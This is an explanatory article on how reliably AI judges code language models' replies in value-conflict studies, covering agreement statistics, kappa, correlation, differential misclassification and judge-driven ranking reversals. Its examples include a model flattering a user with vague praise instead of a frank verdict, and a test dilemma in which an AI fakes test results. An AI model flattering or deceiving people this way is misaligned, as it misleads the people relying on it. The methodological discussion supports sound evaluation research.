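# What a high correlation between an AI judge and human labels shows about the models being judged

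## What does agreement between a judge and human coders measure?

Language models regularly receive requests in which two values conflict, such as when a truthful answer would hurt somebody or a helpful one would put somebody at risk. Researchers study these conflicts to find out which value a model tends to favor, which is called its value priority. To do this they need replies to hundreds or thousands of conflicts, often from a dozen models or more, and few projects can pay people to read them all. So researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, code or score each reply by following a set of instructions. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". To justify it, researchers also have people code a small part of the replies (the validation set) and report how closely the judge and the people agree.

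When a study uses an AI judge, its conclusions about the models rely on a figure such as 85 per cent agreement with human coders, or a correlation of 0.8. Whether that figure supports a conclusion depends on which statistic it is, and even more on what the conclusion is.

### One reply, coded by people and by a judge

In an invented example, a woman sends the first chapter of her father's memoir to the model being evaluated and asks whether a publisher would want it. She adds that he is seventy-eight, that he has worked on it for three years, and that he will read the answer himself. The chapter is poor. The model replies that the harbour scene is vivid, that her father's fondness for his old crew shows on every page, and that some readers may find the middle a little slow.

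Three human coders read this reply and use a codebook to record which value prevailed, honesty or kindness. Two record kindness, because the reply withholds the main fact, that no publisher would take the chapter. The third records honesty, because the reply names a fault. The majority code, kindness, becomes the human label. The judge uses the same codebook but disagrees with the human label, recording honesty and citing the remark about the slow middle.

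A study can also code the same reply for whether the model did what the user asked. Here it did, so the coders and the judge would all record that it complied. If the model had answered that it does not assess unpublished work, they would all record a refusal, but the value code would be hard to assign, because declining spares the father's feelings without telling him anything false. The two codes are easy to confuse because a refusal usually means that safety prevailed when helpfulness and safety conflict, but when honesty and kindness conflict, it doesn't mean that either prevailed. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, so a judge can probably recognize them fairly easily, and high agreement on refusals is weak evidence that the same judge can tell which value prevailed.

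### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the coders and the judge go through 200 such replies, with these results:

| | Judge: honesty prevailed | Judge: kindness prevailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: honesty prevailed | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Humans: kindness prevailed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of replies on which the two codes match. Here they match on 150 plus 20 of the 200 replies, or 85 per cent. That is only five percentage points above the 80 per cent a judge would have reached by recording "honesty" every time without reading anything.

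Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement one would expect if judge and humans handed out their codes independently, each at their own usual rate. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The humans record honesty in 80 per cent of cases and the judge in 85 per cent. By chance, both would record honesty in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of cases and both would record kindness in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.71. The observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that always records honesty scores.

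The table also shows that the judge is much less accurate when kindness prevails over honesty. It correctly labels 150 of the 160 replies in which honesty prevailed, a sensitivity of 94 per cent, but only 20 of the 40 in which kindness did, a specificity of 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The overall agreement of 85 per cent doesn't reveal this difference.

Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa can be as large as the one in this example. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three public collections of human-labelled comparisons. On MT-Bench, where experts had marked the better reply or a tie in 2,391 pairs of chatbot replies, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about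 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap of 33 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for MT-Bench's three labels. But by their own formula, the gap equals p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is raw agreement and p_e is chance agreement. For 85 per cent agreement and a chance rate of one third, that is only 7.5 points. Ties are a more likely cause. The raw figure excludes every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so a judge that seldom declares a tie has a much lower kappa but the same raw agreement. The 33 to 41 points fairly describe how far apart two published figures for the same judge can be, but they overstate the effect of chance.

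The choice of statistic can decide whether a judge passes. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written situation reports for humanitarian work, required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not specify the statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports raw agreement with experts from 0.66 to 0.96 across thirteen studies, with a median of 0.83. On one dataset in the review, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

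Kappa also has a weakness, because it drops when one code is rare. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) had a model turn hospital discharge notes into dated lists of events, and had a judge look for errors in the lists. Only 3.96 per cent of the 15,891 events contained an error. Kappa between the judge and the clinician-verified labels was 0.655, while Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that reacts less to lopsided codes, was 0.972. For the same reason, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa beside the ordinary one. With two codes, the adjusted figure is 2p_o − 1, or 0.70 for the table above, so it repeats the raw agreement on another scale.

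Which number to rely on depends on which code matters for the conclusion. If it is the rare code, the low kappa is a useful warning, and agreement on each code separately is even more useful. In *CliniCIRCA*, this agreement was 0.986 for events without an error and 0.669 for errors.

Neither percent agreement nor kappa shows the direction of the judge's mistakes. If the 10 and the 20 in the table are swapped, agreement is still 85 per cent and kappa is still 0.48, but the judge now finds honesty in 80 per cent of replies and the humans find it in 85 per cent. The judge therefore undercounts honesty by five percentage points instead of overcounting it by five. This signed bias, the judged rate minus the true rate, is what matters most when a study counts codes, and a reader cannot calculate it from the agreement figure.

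### Correlation

When the judge and humans give scores instead of codes, studies tend to report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the judge's ordering of the replies matches the humans'. Suppose people score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for honesty, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both correlations are 1, even though the judge scores every reply two points higher than the humans do.

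*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed around this weakness. In it, 54 judges scored the accuracy of 1,994 answers, each also scored by three people. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of 0.80 or more with the average human score, but nine of those failed the next requirement, a kappa at the level that people reach with one another. As an illustration, the paper describes a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

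A later stage of the *CliniCIRCA* work shows that a judge can rank summaries much as annotators do and still report far too many errors. The judge listed errors in 52 summaries of patient histories, and annotators struck out whatever was not a mistake. They kept 39 of the 262 errors it had flagged. The Spearman correlation between the two counts for each summary was 0.768, so summaries with more flags tended to have more real errors. Pearson's r was lower, at 0.511, mostly because of one summary with 100 flags, of which annotators kept 5. Lin's concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the two sets of numbers are identical and falls with any difference in level, was 0.103.

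That judge would work fairly well for deciding which summaries to check first, but its counts would be off by a factor of nearly seven if published as error rates. Even the 0.768 probably overstates how well the judge agrees with the annotators. They worked from the judge's flags, so their count could never exceed the judge's, and the 34 summaries without any flags were counted as perfect matches at zero.

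Correlation and kappa differ little when a code has only two options, such as honesty and kindness. For the table of 200 replies, Pearson's r is 0.49 and kappa is 0.48. The meaning of a "high correlation" in a study of value conflicts therefore depends on whether the judge gave codes, scores, or totals for whole models.

### People as the baseline

People do not agree perfectly with each other, so the usual way to decide whether a judge is good enough is to compare its agreement with people to their agreement with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* the average kappa between two human annotators was 0.801. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI replies, had six annotators decide whether a reply showed a given fault. The judge agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76). In *AI scientists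 produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the judge agreed with people more often (95.7 per cent) than people agreed with each other (92.6 per cent).

Such comparisons are fair only if the judge and the humans are scored against the same kind of label, and often they aren't. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that studies commonly score the judge against a pooled human label, such as the panel's median, but score the humans against one another. Pooling averages out individual differences, so the judge is compared with a more stable label than each human is. This can make the judge look more reliable than a person when it is not.

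Their remedy is to hold out each rater in turn and compare that rater with the median of the rest. They applied it to three software engineering datasets in which people had rated summaries of code, the notes programmers attach to a change, and the readability of code. Overall, the best judges from the original studies all fell below the human baseline. Software ratings differ greatly from moral ones, but the unfairness comes from the arithmetic, so it would occur with any kind of rating.

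The same work shows how much disagreement among raters an average can hide. Only 21 per cent of the programmers' notes got the same score from all six raters for how well they explained the reason for a change. On the other 79 per cent, a judge that agrees with the majority disagrees with at least one rater. In an extreme case from the healthcare review, one judge matched at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but matched the majority of experts 51 per cent of the time. With value conflicts, coders may also disagree because their own values differ, in which case training would not make them agree.

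Some studies also report that a judge agrees with itself, giving the same answer when they run it again. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable of the judges they re-ran, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was also the most prone to favour a reply because of its place in the pair, a mistake it repeated on every run.

A judge's agreement figure also varies with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

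### The claims that studies build on judged replies

Nobody runs a judge over thousands of replies in order to learn the code of each one. The codes are raw material, and studies make quite different things from them. Roughly in order of ambition:

1. In this reply, kindness prevailed over honesty.
2. Model A lets honesty prevail in 85 per cent of such conflicts.
3. Model A favours honesty more often than model B does.
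4. Of these twelve models, A favours honesty most, then F, then C, and so on down.
5. Within model A, honesty ranks above kindness, and kindness above loyalty.
6. A new prompt, or a round of training, made model A favour honesty more.

Agreement on single replies is direct evidence of how reliably the judge codes a single reply, but even for that purpose the overall figure is too coarse, because agreement differs between codes. In the table of 200 replies, the human label matches the judge's for 150 of the 170 that the judge marked as honesty (88 per cent), but for only 20 of the 30 that it marked as kindness (67 per cent).

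A judge's rate for a whole model is accurate when its mistakes in the two directions cancel out, even if it gets many individual replies wrong. In the dated event lists of *CliniCIRCA*, human reviewers counted 608 timing errors and the judge counted 602. But the reviewers found 175 cases in which the model had invented a date for an event known only to have happened before the admission, and the judge missed 169 of them. Other complaints, many of them about whether a date was precise enough, brought the judge's total close to the reviewers'. The judge's list would therefore have misled anyone using it to learn what kind of mistake the model makes.

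To compare two models, a study needs the judge to make similar errors on both. If the errors differ, even an accurate judge can put the models in the wrong order. A ranking of several models needs similar errors across every adjacent pair. Ranking the values within one model involves codes with separate definitions, and a judge may count a faint sign of honesty but only a strong sign of loyalty. A prompt or a round of training may change the style of a model's replies along with the values in them, so that the judge's errors change too. An agreement figure from one pooled validation set does not test any of these conditions.

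### Two studies of value priorities

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. To build them, the researchers drew random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users, and had three models write user requests that force a trade-off between the two values in each pair. They also produced versions of each request that strongly favour one value. In one request, for example, the user wants a paragraph assuring a board that a move to the cloud will save exactly half the IT budget, with no caveats.

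Claude 4 Opus did the coding. For each scenario, it first wrote a rubric for each of the two values, listing seven answering strategies from extreme opposition (0) to extreme favour (6). It then read all twelve replies side by side and placed each one on both scales. The prompt named the model above each reply, and one of the twelve replies was Claude 4 Opus's own. The researchers coded refusals separately, by degree, from flat rejection to a soft refusal that offers alternatives.

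The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. These scenarios also suggested problems in the written rules that companies train their models on. Where the five OpenAI models disagreed most with each other, all five broke OpenAI's published specification far more often than in other scenarios. Each company's models also had a recognisable profile of value priorities. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. To find these profiles, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus name, in its own words, the values that set each model's reply apart from the others. Software sorted those names into 26 categories, and the researchers counted them, without using the 0-to-6 scores.

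Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report no human labels for the value scores. They do report agreement among three AI evaluators on a related task, judging whether a reply complies with OpenAI's specification. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of the replies, o3 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 per cent, so the violation rate depends considerably on the judge. The company profiles may well be real, since one model's count for some values is 4.5 times another's, and a judge would have to be very lopsided to produce that gap if the models did not differ. But the evidence for the profiles is the size of these differences, without any comparison with human coders.

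*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures models' values without judging their replies. Its method, LitmusValues, uses 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system finds that another AI has been faking test results, and that exposing it would halt clinical trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes, such as Truthfulness, Care and Privacy. The evaluated model must answer only "Action 1" or "Action 2", and each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other. Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, then rank the 16 values for each model based on these wins.

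All the leading models ranked Privacy first or second, and Creativity, Adaptability and Learning near the bottom. They differed on Care, which was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 28 models, those that ranked Privacy higher tended to do better on HarmBench, a separate test of resistance to harmful requests (rank correlation 0.51), and those that ranked Care higher tended to do worse (−0.48).

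A forced choice makes the judge unnecessary because the reply is already in coded form. A short program can read "Action 1", and the model's writing style doesn't affect the result. Claude still labelled the actions with values, but it did so before any evaluated model had answered, so a wrong label cannot depend on which model made the choice. This makes comparisons between models more reliable than they would be if a judge read free text. The order of values within a model is more vulnerable to labelling errors because it depends on Claude's labels throughout.

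The human check on those labels was modest. Two annotators rated how strongly each listed value supports its action in 150 dilemmas, and the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. The study's weighted kappa of 0.61 measures how well the two annotators agreed with each other, not with Claude. Their task did not include looking for values that Claude had left out.

A forced choice changes what the study measures. The reply about the memoir, with its praise and one soft criticism, could not occur in LitmusValues, where the model would have to choose between telling the father the truth and sparing him. Two formats that need no judge can also give contradictory results. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, both models ranked Privacy fourteenth of 16, but in the dilemmas both ranked it first. Across all 16 values, the rank correlation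 between the stated and chosen orders was slightly negative for both models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) likewise found that priorities shift towards established practice, personal agency and the welfare of people close by when abstract questionnaire items are replaced with concrete conflicts. A forced choice therefore removes the judge's error but doesn't settle which format shows a model's priorities. To draw conclusions about free replies, which are what most people get from these models, a person or an AI judge still has to read and code the text.

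## How can an accurate judge put two models in the wrong order?

The claim that model A favours honesty more often than model B is about the gap between two rates. A judge that codes nine in ten replies correctly can still get that gap wrong, or even reverse it, if its mistakes change A's rate differently from B's.

### Signed bias and the gap between two models

Let p be the share of a model's replies in which honesty truly prevailed, taking the human labels as the truth. The judge has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp on that model's replies. It correctly records honesty in a share Se × p of them and wrongly records it in a share (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The judged rate q is the sum of the two:

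q = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Subtracting the true rate gives the signed bias b:

b = q − p = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se) × p

The first term is the share of replies that the judge wrongly marks as honest, and the second is the share it wrongly marks as not honest. In the earlier table of 200 replies, these are 10 and 5 per cent, so the judge overcounts honest replies by five percentage points.

For two models, each judged rate is the true rate plus that model's bias. The error in the gap is therefore the difference between the two biases:

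(q_A − q_B) − (p_A − p_B) = b_A − b_B

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, uses this identity for comparisons between prompts, but the algebra is the same for models. A bias that is equal for both models cancels, so a judge that overcounted honesty by 20 points on every model would still report every gap correctly. But a judge with a small average bias can report a badly wrong gap if the bias is positive for one model and negative for the other.

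Epidemiologists have known this since the 1950s, and Crayton credits Bross (1954) and Copeland and colleagues (1977). They call it differential misclassification, which means that a test makes errors at different rates in the groups a study compares. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives the example of women who work night shifts. If they go to breast cancer screening less often than other women, doctors will miss more of their cancers, and night work will look safer than it is. In a study of language models, the models correspond to the groups and the judge to the screening.

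### A judge with 90 per cent agreement that reverses the order

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 requests in which honesty and kindness conflict, and both people and an AI judge label every reply.

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty prevailed, by human labels | 600 | 550 | 1,150 |
| Honesty that the judge misses | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Honesty that the judge wrongly adds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
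| Honesty prevailed, by the judge | 500 | 650 | 1,150 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Model A is more honest than model B by five points, but the judge puts B ahead by fifteen. The judge's bias, minus ten points for A and plus ten for B, accounts for the twenty-point difference between the true and judged gaps. The usual checks don't reveal the error, because agreement and kappa are reasonably good for each model and for the pool, and the pooled judged rate of 57.5 per cent matches the true rate.

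Model A might tell a daughter that no publisher would take her father's chapter, but only after a paragraph praising the harbour scene, and the judge might mistake the praise for the verdict. Model B might begin with "I'll be frank with you" and then say nothing frank, and the judge might count the response as frank anyway. If the models did this habitually, the judge would consistently underrate Model A's frankness and overrate Model B's, which could put them in the wrong order.

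Real judges differ in leniency even when they are almost equally accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs on a classification task and found an average accuracy of 96.5 per cent, with the lowest at 92.7. On a subset of near-agreement items, however, the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A judge at either extreme will bias the score of a model that writes many borderline replies more than the score of a model that writes few.

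### A less accurate judge that keeps the order

Suppose a second judge has 85 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity on both models. It agrees with the human labels 85 per cent of the time, and its kappa is about 0.7. It marks as honest 510 of model A's 600 honest replies and 60 of its other 400, for a total of 570. The same calculation gives 535 for model B. Model A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.5.

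The shrinkage follows from the formula for q. When sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one judged rate from the other leaves

q_A − q_B = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_A − p_B)

Here the factor, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1, or 0.7. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a linear filter, because it scales every true gap by the same amount. The models stay in the right order as long as J is above zero, which only requires the judge to do better than chance.

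Crayton points out that a judge with the same error rates on two models can still have a different bias for each, because the models give different numbers of honest and dishonest replies. The second judge's bias is minus 3 points for A and minus 1.5 for B, so the gap it measures between them is 1.5 points smaller than the true gap.

If each type of error stays below 50 per cent and is equally common in both groups, the observed gap has the right direction and is never larger than the true gap. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) called this a possible comfort to people who compare disease rates. The errors still reduce statistical power. With 1,000 independent replies from each model, the true gap of 5 points is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which most studies would report as significant. The judged gap of 3.5 points is only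 about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Roughly twice as many replies would make up for the loss.

More replies would only make the first judge's wrong order look more certain, because its gap of 15 points in the wrong direction is already almost seven standard errors from zero.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it increases with J. In one of their cases, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 replies, of which 8.3 per cent contained one. The first judge had 85 per cent accuracy and a J of 0.61, and the second had 90 per cent accuracy and a J of 0.49. Although the second judge is more accurate, it would shrink a ten-point gap between models to about five points, while the first would shrink it to about six.

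They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking in 75.2 per cent of cases, compared with 67.5 per cent for plain accuracy.

That is good advice if each judge makes the same errors on every model, as the simulation assumes, but it can fail otherwise. In the example of A and B, the judge that reverses the order has a pooled balanced accuracy of about 90 per cent and the judge that keeps the order has 85 per cent, so choosing by balanced accuracy would lead to the wrong judge.

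### How unequal the errors have to be

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the shrinkage from the harm done by unequal errors. Applied to models A and B, with J_B for the judge's J on model B, the decomposition is

q_A − q_B = J_B × (p_A − p_B) + δ

δ = (Se_A − Se_B) × p_A + (Sp_B − Sp_A) × (1 − p_A)

The first part is the true gap after shrinkage. The second part, δ, is zero if the judge makes the same errors on both models. The order reverses when δ has the opposite sign to the shrunken gap and is larger in size. For the judge with 90 per cent agreement, the shrunken gap is 3.9 points in A's favour and δ is 18.9 points in B's, which gives the 15-point lead for B.

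When the models are close, δ can be far smaller than that and still decide the order. If the second judge's sensitivity on model A's replies were 79 per cent instead of 85, with everything else unchanged, it would report 53.4 per cent honesty for A and 53.5 for B, and the five-point lead would be gone. A validation set would be unlikely to reveal the difference in sensitivity. With 100 replies from each model, the standard error on that difference is almost seven points, which is larger than the difference itself.

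Epidemiologists have reached the same conclusion about error rates that are only roughly equal. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which slightly unequal error rates remove the guarantee that errors only shrink an effect.

The true rates determine which kind of error distorts the gap more. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, found that in medical screening most of the bias comes from false positives, especially from the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates. The formula for δ suggests why. If a condition affects 5 per cent of people, a ten-point difference in specificity moves the gap by 9.5 points, while a ten-point difference in sensitivity moves it by half a point. In a study where 80 or 90 per cent of replies are honest, a difference in sensitivity moves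 the gap more.

Reversals also happen in practice. One of Li's judges put two customer-service agents in the wrong order, despite a nine-point gap between them, because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect whether the task succeeded.

A judge can put two models in the wrong order even if it treats them the same way. Li also considers a judge whose errors depend only on the task and on whether the agent truly succeeded. To apply this to value conflicts, suppose that A and B behave alike in 850 of 1,000 conflicts. Only A is honest in 100 of the others, and only B is honest in the remaining 50, so A leads by five percentage points.

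The 100 conflicts where A does better are subtle. The judge marks 60 per cent of the honest replies to them as honest, and 30 per cent of the others, so its J there is 0.3. The 50 conflicts where B does better are plain, and its J there is 0.9. The conflicts where the models behave alike add nothing to the expected gap. The expected judged gap is therefore (100 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.9) / 1,000 = −0.015, a lead of 1.5 points for B.

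This judge treats the two models the same way on any single conflict. It can also reach high agreement with the human labels through 850 conflicts that don't affect the comparison between the models.

### What an agreement figure guarantees by itself

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much bias a given level of agreement leaves room for. Suppose the judge agrees with the human labels on a share r of a model's replies. The remaining share, 1 − r, consists of misses and wrong additions. The signed bias is the additions minus the misses, so it is largest when all the errors are of one kind, and then it equals 1 − r in one direction or the other. (The model must have enough replies of the relevant sort for the judge to get wrong.)

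In the worst case, the judge overstates one model's rate by 1 − r and understates the other's by the same amount. Without further assumptions, agreement therefore guarantees the correct order of two models only if their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points at 85 per cent agreement and 20 points at 90 per cent. The example of A and B is exactly at this limit, with biases of minus ten and plus ten points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99 per cent for each model separately to rank them safely on this basis.

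In larger studies, it matters a good deal whether agreement is measured for each model or only pooled. With pooled agreement of 90 per cent over twelve models, the judge could have coded ten of them perfectly and got 60 per cent of the codes wrong on the other two. No gap between those two models would then be large enough to guarantee that the judge had ranked them correctly.

Another of their results concerns judges weaker than the models they assess. Suppose a test has two options per question and the judge marks each model against the judge's own answers, 80 per cent of which are right. Two stronger models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some others, so one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 95.

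Both models match the judge on the 80 per cent of questions that it gets right. On the rest, the judge gives credit only to a model that repeats its mistake. The first model repeats the judge's mistakes on 10 per cent of all questions and the second on 5 per cent. The judge therefore scores them 90 and 85, although their true accuracies are 90 and 95. For models like these, the judged score is the judge's own accuracy plus the model's error rate, so each point of real improvement lowers a model's judged score by a point. The judge will exactly reverse the order of any set of models that make only some of its mistakes and no others.

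Dorner and colleagues also tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79 per cent of the questions right, as the answer key for the ten top-scoring models. The order of those models changed a great deal, though it didn't reverse completely.

A judge of value conflicts uses a codebook rather than an answer key, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But coding honesty sometimes requires a correct assessment of the facts. If the judge wrongly rates the father's chapter as publishable, it may code "no publisher would take this" as a harsh mistake and the vague praise as an honest opinion. The better the evaluated models are at assessing a manuscript, the more often a weaker judge would mark their accurate assessments as mistakes.

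### Are these only worst cases?

We shouldn't expect a judge to reach this bound, which Dorner and colleagues call a worst case. Every error on one model would have to be a miss and every error on the other an addition. Usually, both kinds of error occur on every model and partly cancel. A general weakness in the judge, such as reading politeness as kindness, will probably affect all the models to some extent, and the shared part of the bias drops out of the comparison.

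Dorner and colleagues also show that, with enough replies, the ranking is correct if the judge's bias for every model is smaller than half the smallest true gap between models. For A and B, that means a bias of less than 2.5 points in either direction. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the judge with 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity has a bias of minus 3 points on A and still ranks the two models correctly.

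Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, offer some support for the reply. They estimated rankings from judges' scores on five benchmarks, first assuming that each judge makes the same errors on every model, then allowing the errors to differ more and more between models. The correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95 on three benchmarks. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models started far apart on MT-Bench, one of the three stable benchmarks, and close together on Omni-MATH.

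This test measured how rankings respond to assumed differences in error, so it doesn't establish how large the real differences are. It does suggest that the reply holds for models 20 or 30 points apart, since reversing their order would take something close to the worst case. But a six-point difference in sensitivity, which isn't extreme, was enough to reverse models five points apart.

### Three or more codes

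So far, every reply has been coded as either honesty or kindness. Many codebooks need a third code, such as "balanced" for replies that serve both values or "neither" for refusals. With a third code, the judge can put two models in the wrong order even if it makes exactly the same errors on every model.

Suppose a judge always codes kind replies correctly. It codes 90 per cent of honest replies as honest and the other 10 per cent as balanced. It codes 70 per cent of balanced replies as balanced and the other 30 per cent as honest. These rates are the same for models C and D, but D gives balanced replies much more often.

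| | Honesty | Balanced | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, human labels | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Model C, judge | 48% | 12% | 40% |
| Model D, human labels | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Model D, judge | 52.5% | 32.5% | 15% |

Honesty prevails more often in C, but the judge's labels show it prevailing more often in D, because D has four times as many balanced replies that the judge can mislabel as honesty. Merging "balanced" and "kindness" into a single code, "honesty did not prevail", doesn't solve the problem, because the judge's specificity would then be 94 per cent on C and 78 per cent on D, so its error rate would differ between the two models.

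Vossler and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in general, no reanalysis of the judge's codes can recover the order. The table shows why. A perfect judge would have produced the same judged figures if honesty had prevailed in 48 per cent of C's replies and 52.5 per cent of D's. Someone with only these figures cannot tell whether they came from that judge, in which case D leads, or from the flawed one, in which case C does. The same holds for average scores on scales with three or more levels, such as the 0-to-6 scale that Zhang and colleagues used for values.

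This ambiguity cannot arise with two codes. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model and it does better than chance, a model with a higher true rate always gets a higher judged rate, so the order is right even if the judge's accuracy is unknown. Vossler and colleagues extend this result to judges whose error rates differ only on their own replies, but this requires at least two judges and four models.

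Epidemiologists encountered this problem earlier. Gullen and colleagues expected the reassuring properties of equal errors to hold with more than two classes, such as absent, mild, moderate and severe disease, but only as an intuition. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, then gave counterexamples in which exposure to a hazard had several levels. Equal errors could exaggerate the effect of an intermediate level or reverse its direction. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, a 2026 review, lists exposures with several categories among the exceptions to the rule that equal errors only weaken an effect.

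In studies of value conflicts, the third code is likely to matter most in comparisons between a cautious model and a forthright one. The cautious model will refuse more often and give more replies that try to serve both values, so how the judge codes those replies will have a larger effect on the cautious model's rates.

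## How often do judges rank models as humans do?

The reversals described so far came mostly from invented numbers. To learn how often real judges put models in the wrong order, researchers compare a judge's ranking with a human ranking of the same models. Most of this work is about which model gives the better replies, because large collections of human votes exist for that question.

### From single verdicts to a ranking

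A ranking needs one number for each model. The simplest is the mean score, which averages the judge's scores over all of a model's replies. For a yes-or-no code such as "honesty prevailed", the mean is the share of replies coded yes. Another option is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model's reply beats another model's reply to the same request.

The Bradley-Terry method gives each model i a strength s_i and assumes that

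P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A model of strength 3 should therefore beat a model of strength 1 three times out of four. Software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. This lets researchers rank models that were never compared directly, because a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The Elo ratings in LitmusValues use the same formula.

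Ranking models by the number of comparisons they win can give a different order from ranking them by mean score. If model A scores 5, 5 and 0 for honesty on three requests and model B scores 4 each time, A wins two of the three comparisons but B has the higher mean.

To compare two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of models and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

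τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of model pairs that the judge and humans order differently is (1 − τ) / 2, so a tau of 0.8 means they disagree on one pair in ten.

### Forty-eight judges and 63 models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how well judges rank models. Each of 48 judge set-ups scored the replies of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight set-ups were reward models, which output a single quality score for a reply. The other 40 were ten general language models, each prompted in four ways: to give a score out of 100, to choose a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", to answer whether the reply was good, or to compare it with a reply from an older GPT-4.

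The human ranking covered 59 of the models and came from about 300,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The best result from many combinations came from the judge Qwen2.5-72B with the verbal labels, which reached a tau of 0.83 and put roughly 145 of the 1,711 pairs in the wrong order. The averages for the four ways of prompting ran from 0.68 to 0.75, which corresponds to about one pair in six to one in eight in the wrong order. The choice between mean, win rate and Bradley-Terry made no significant difference.

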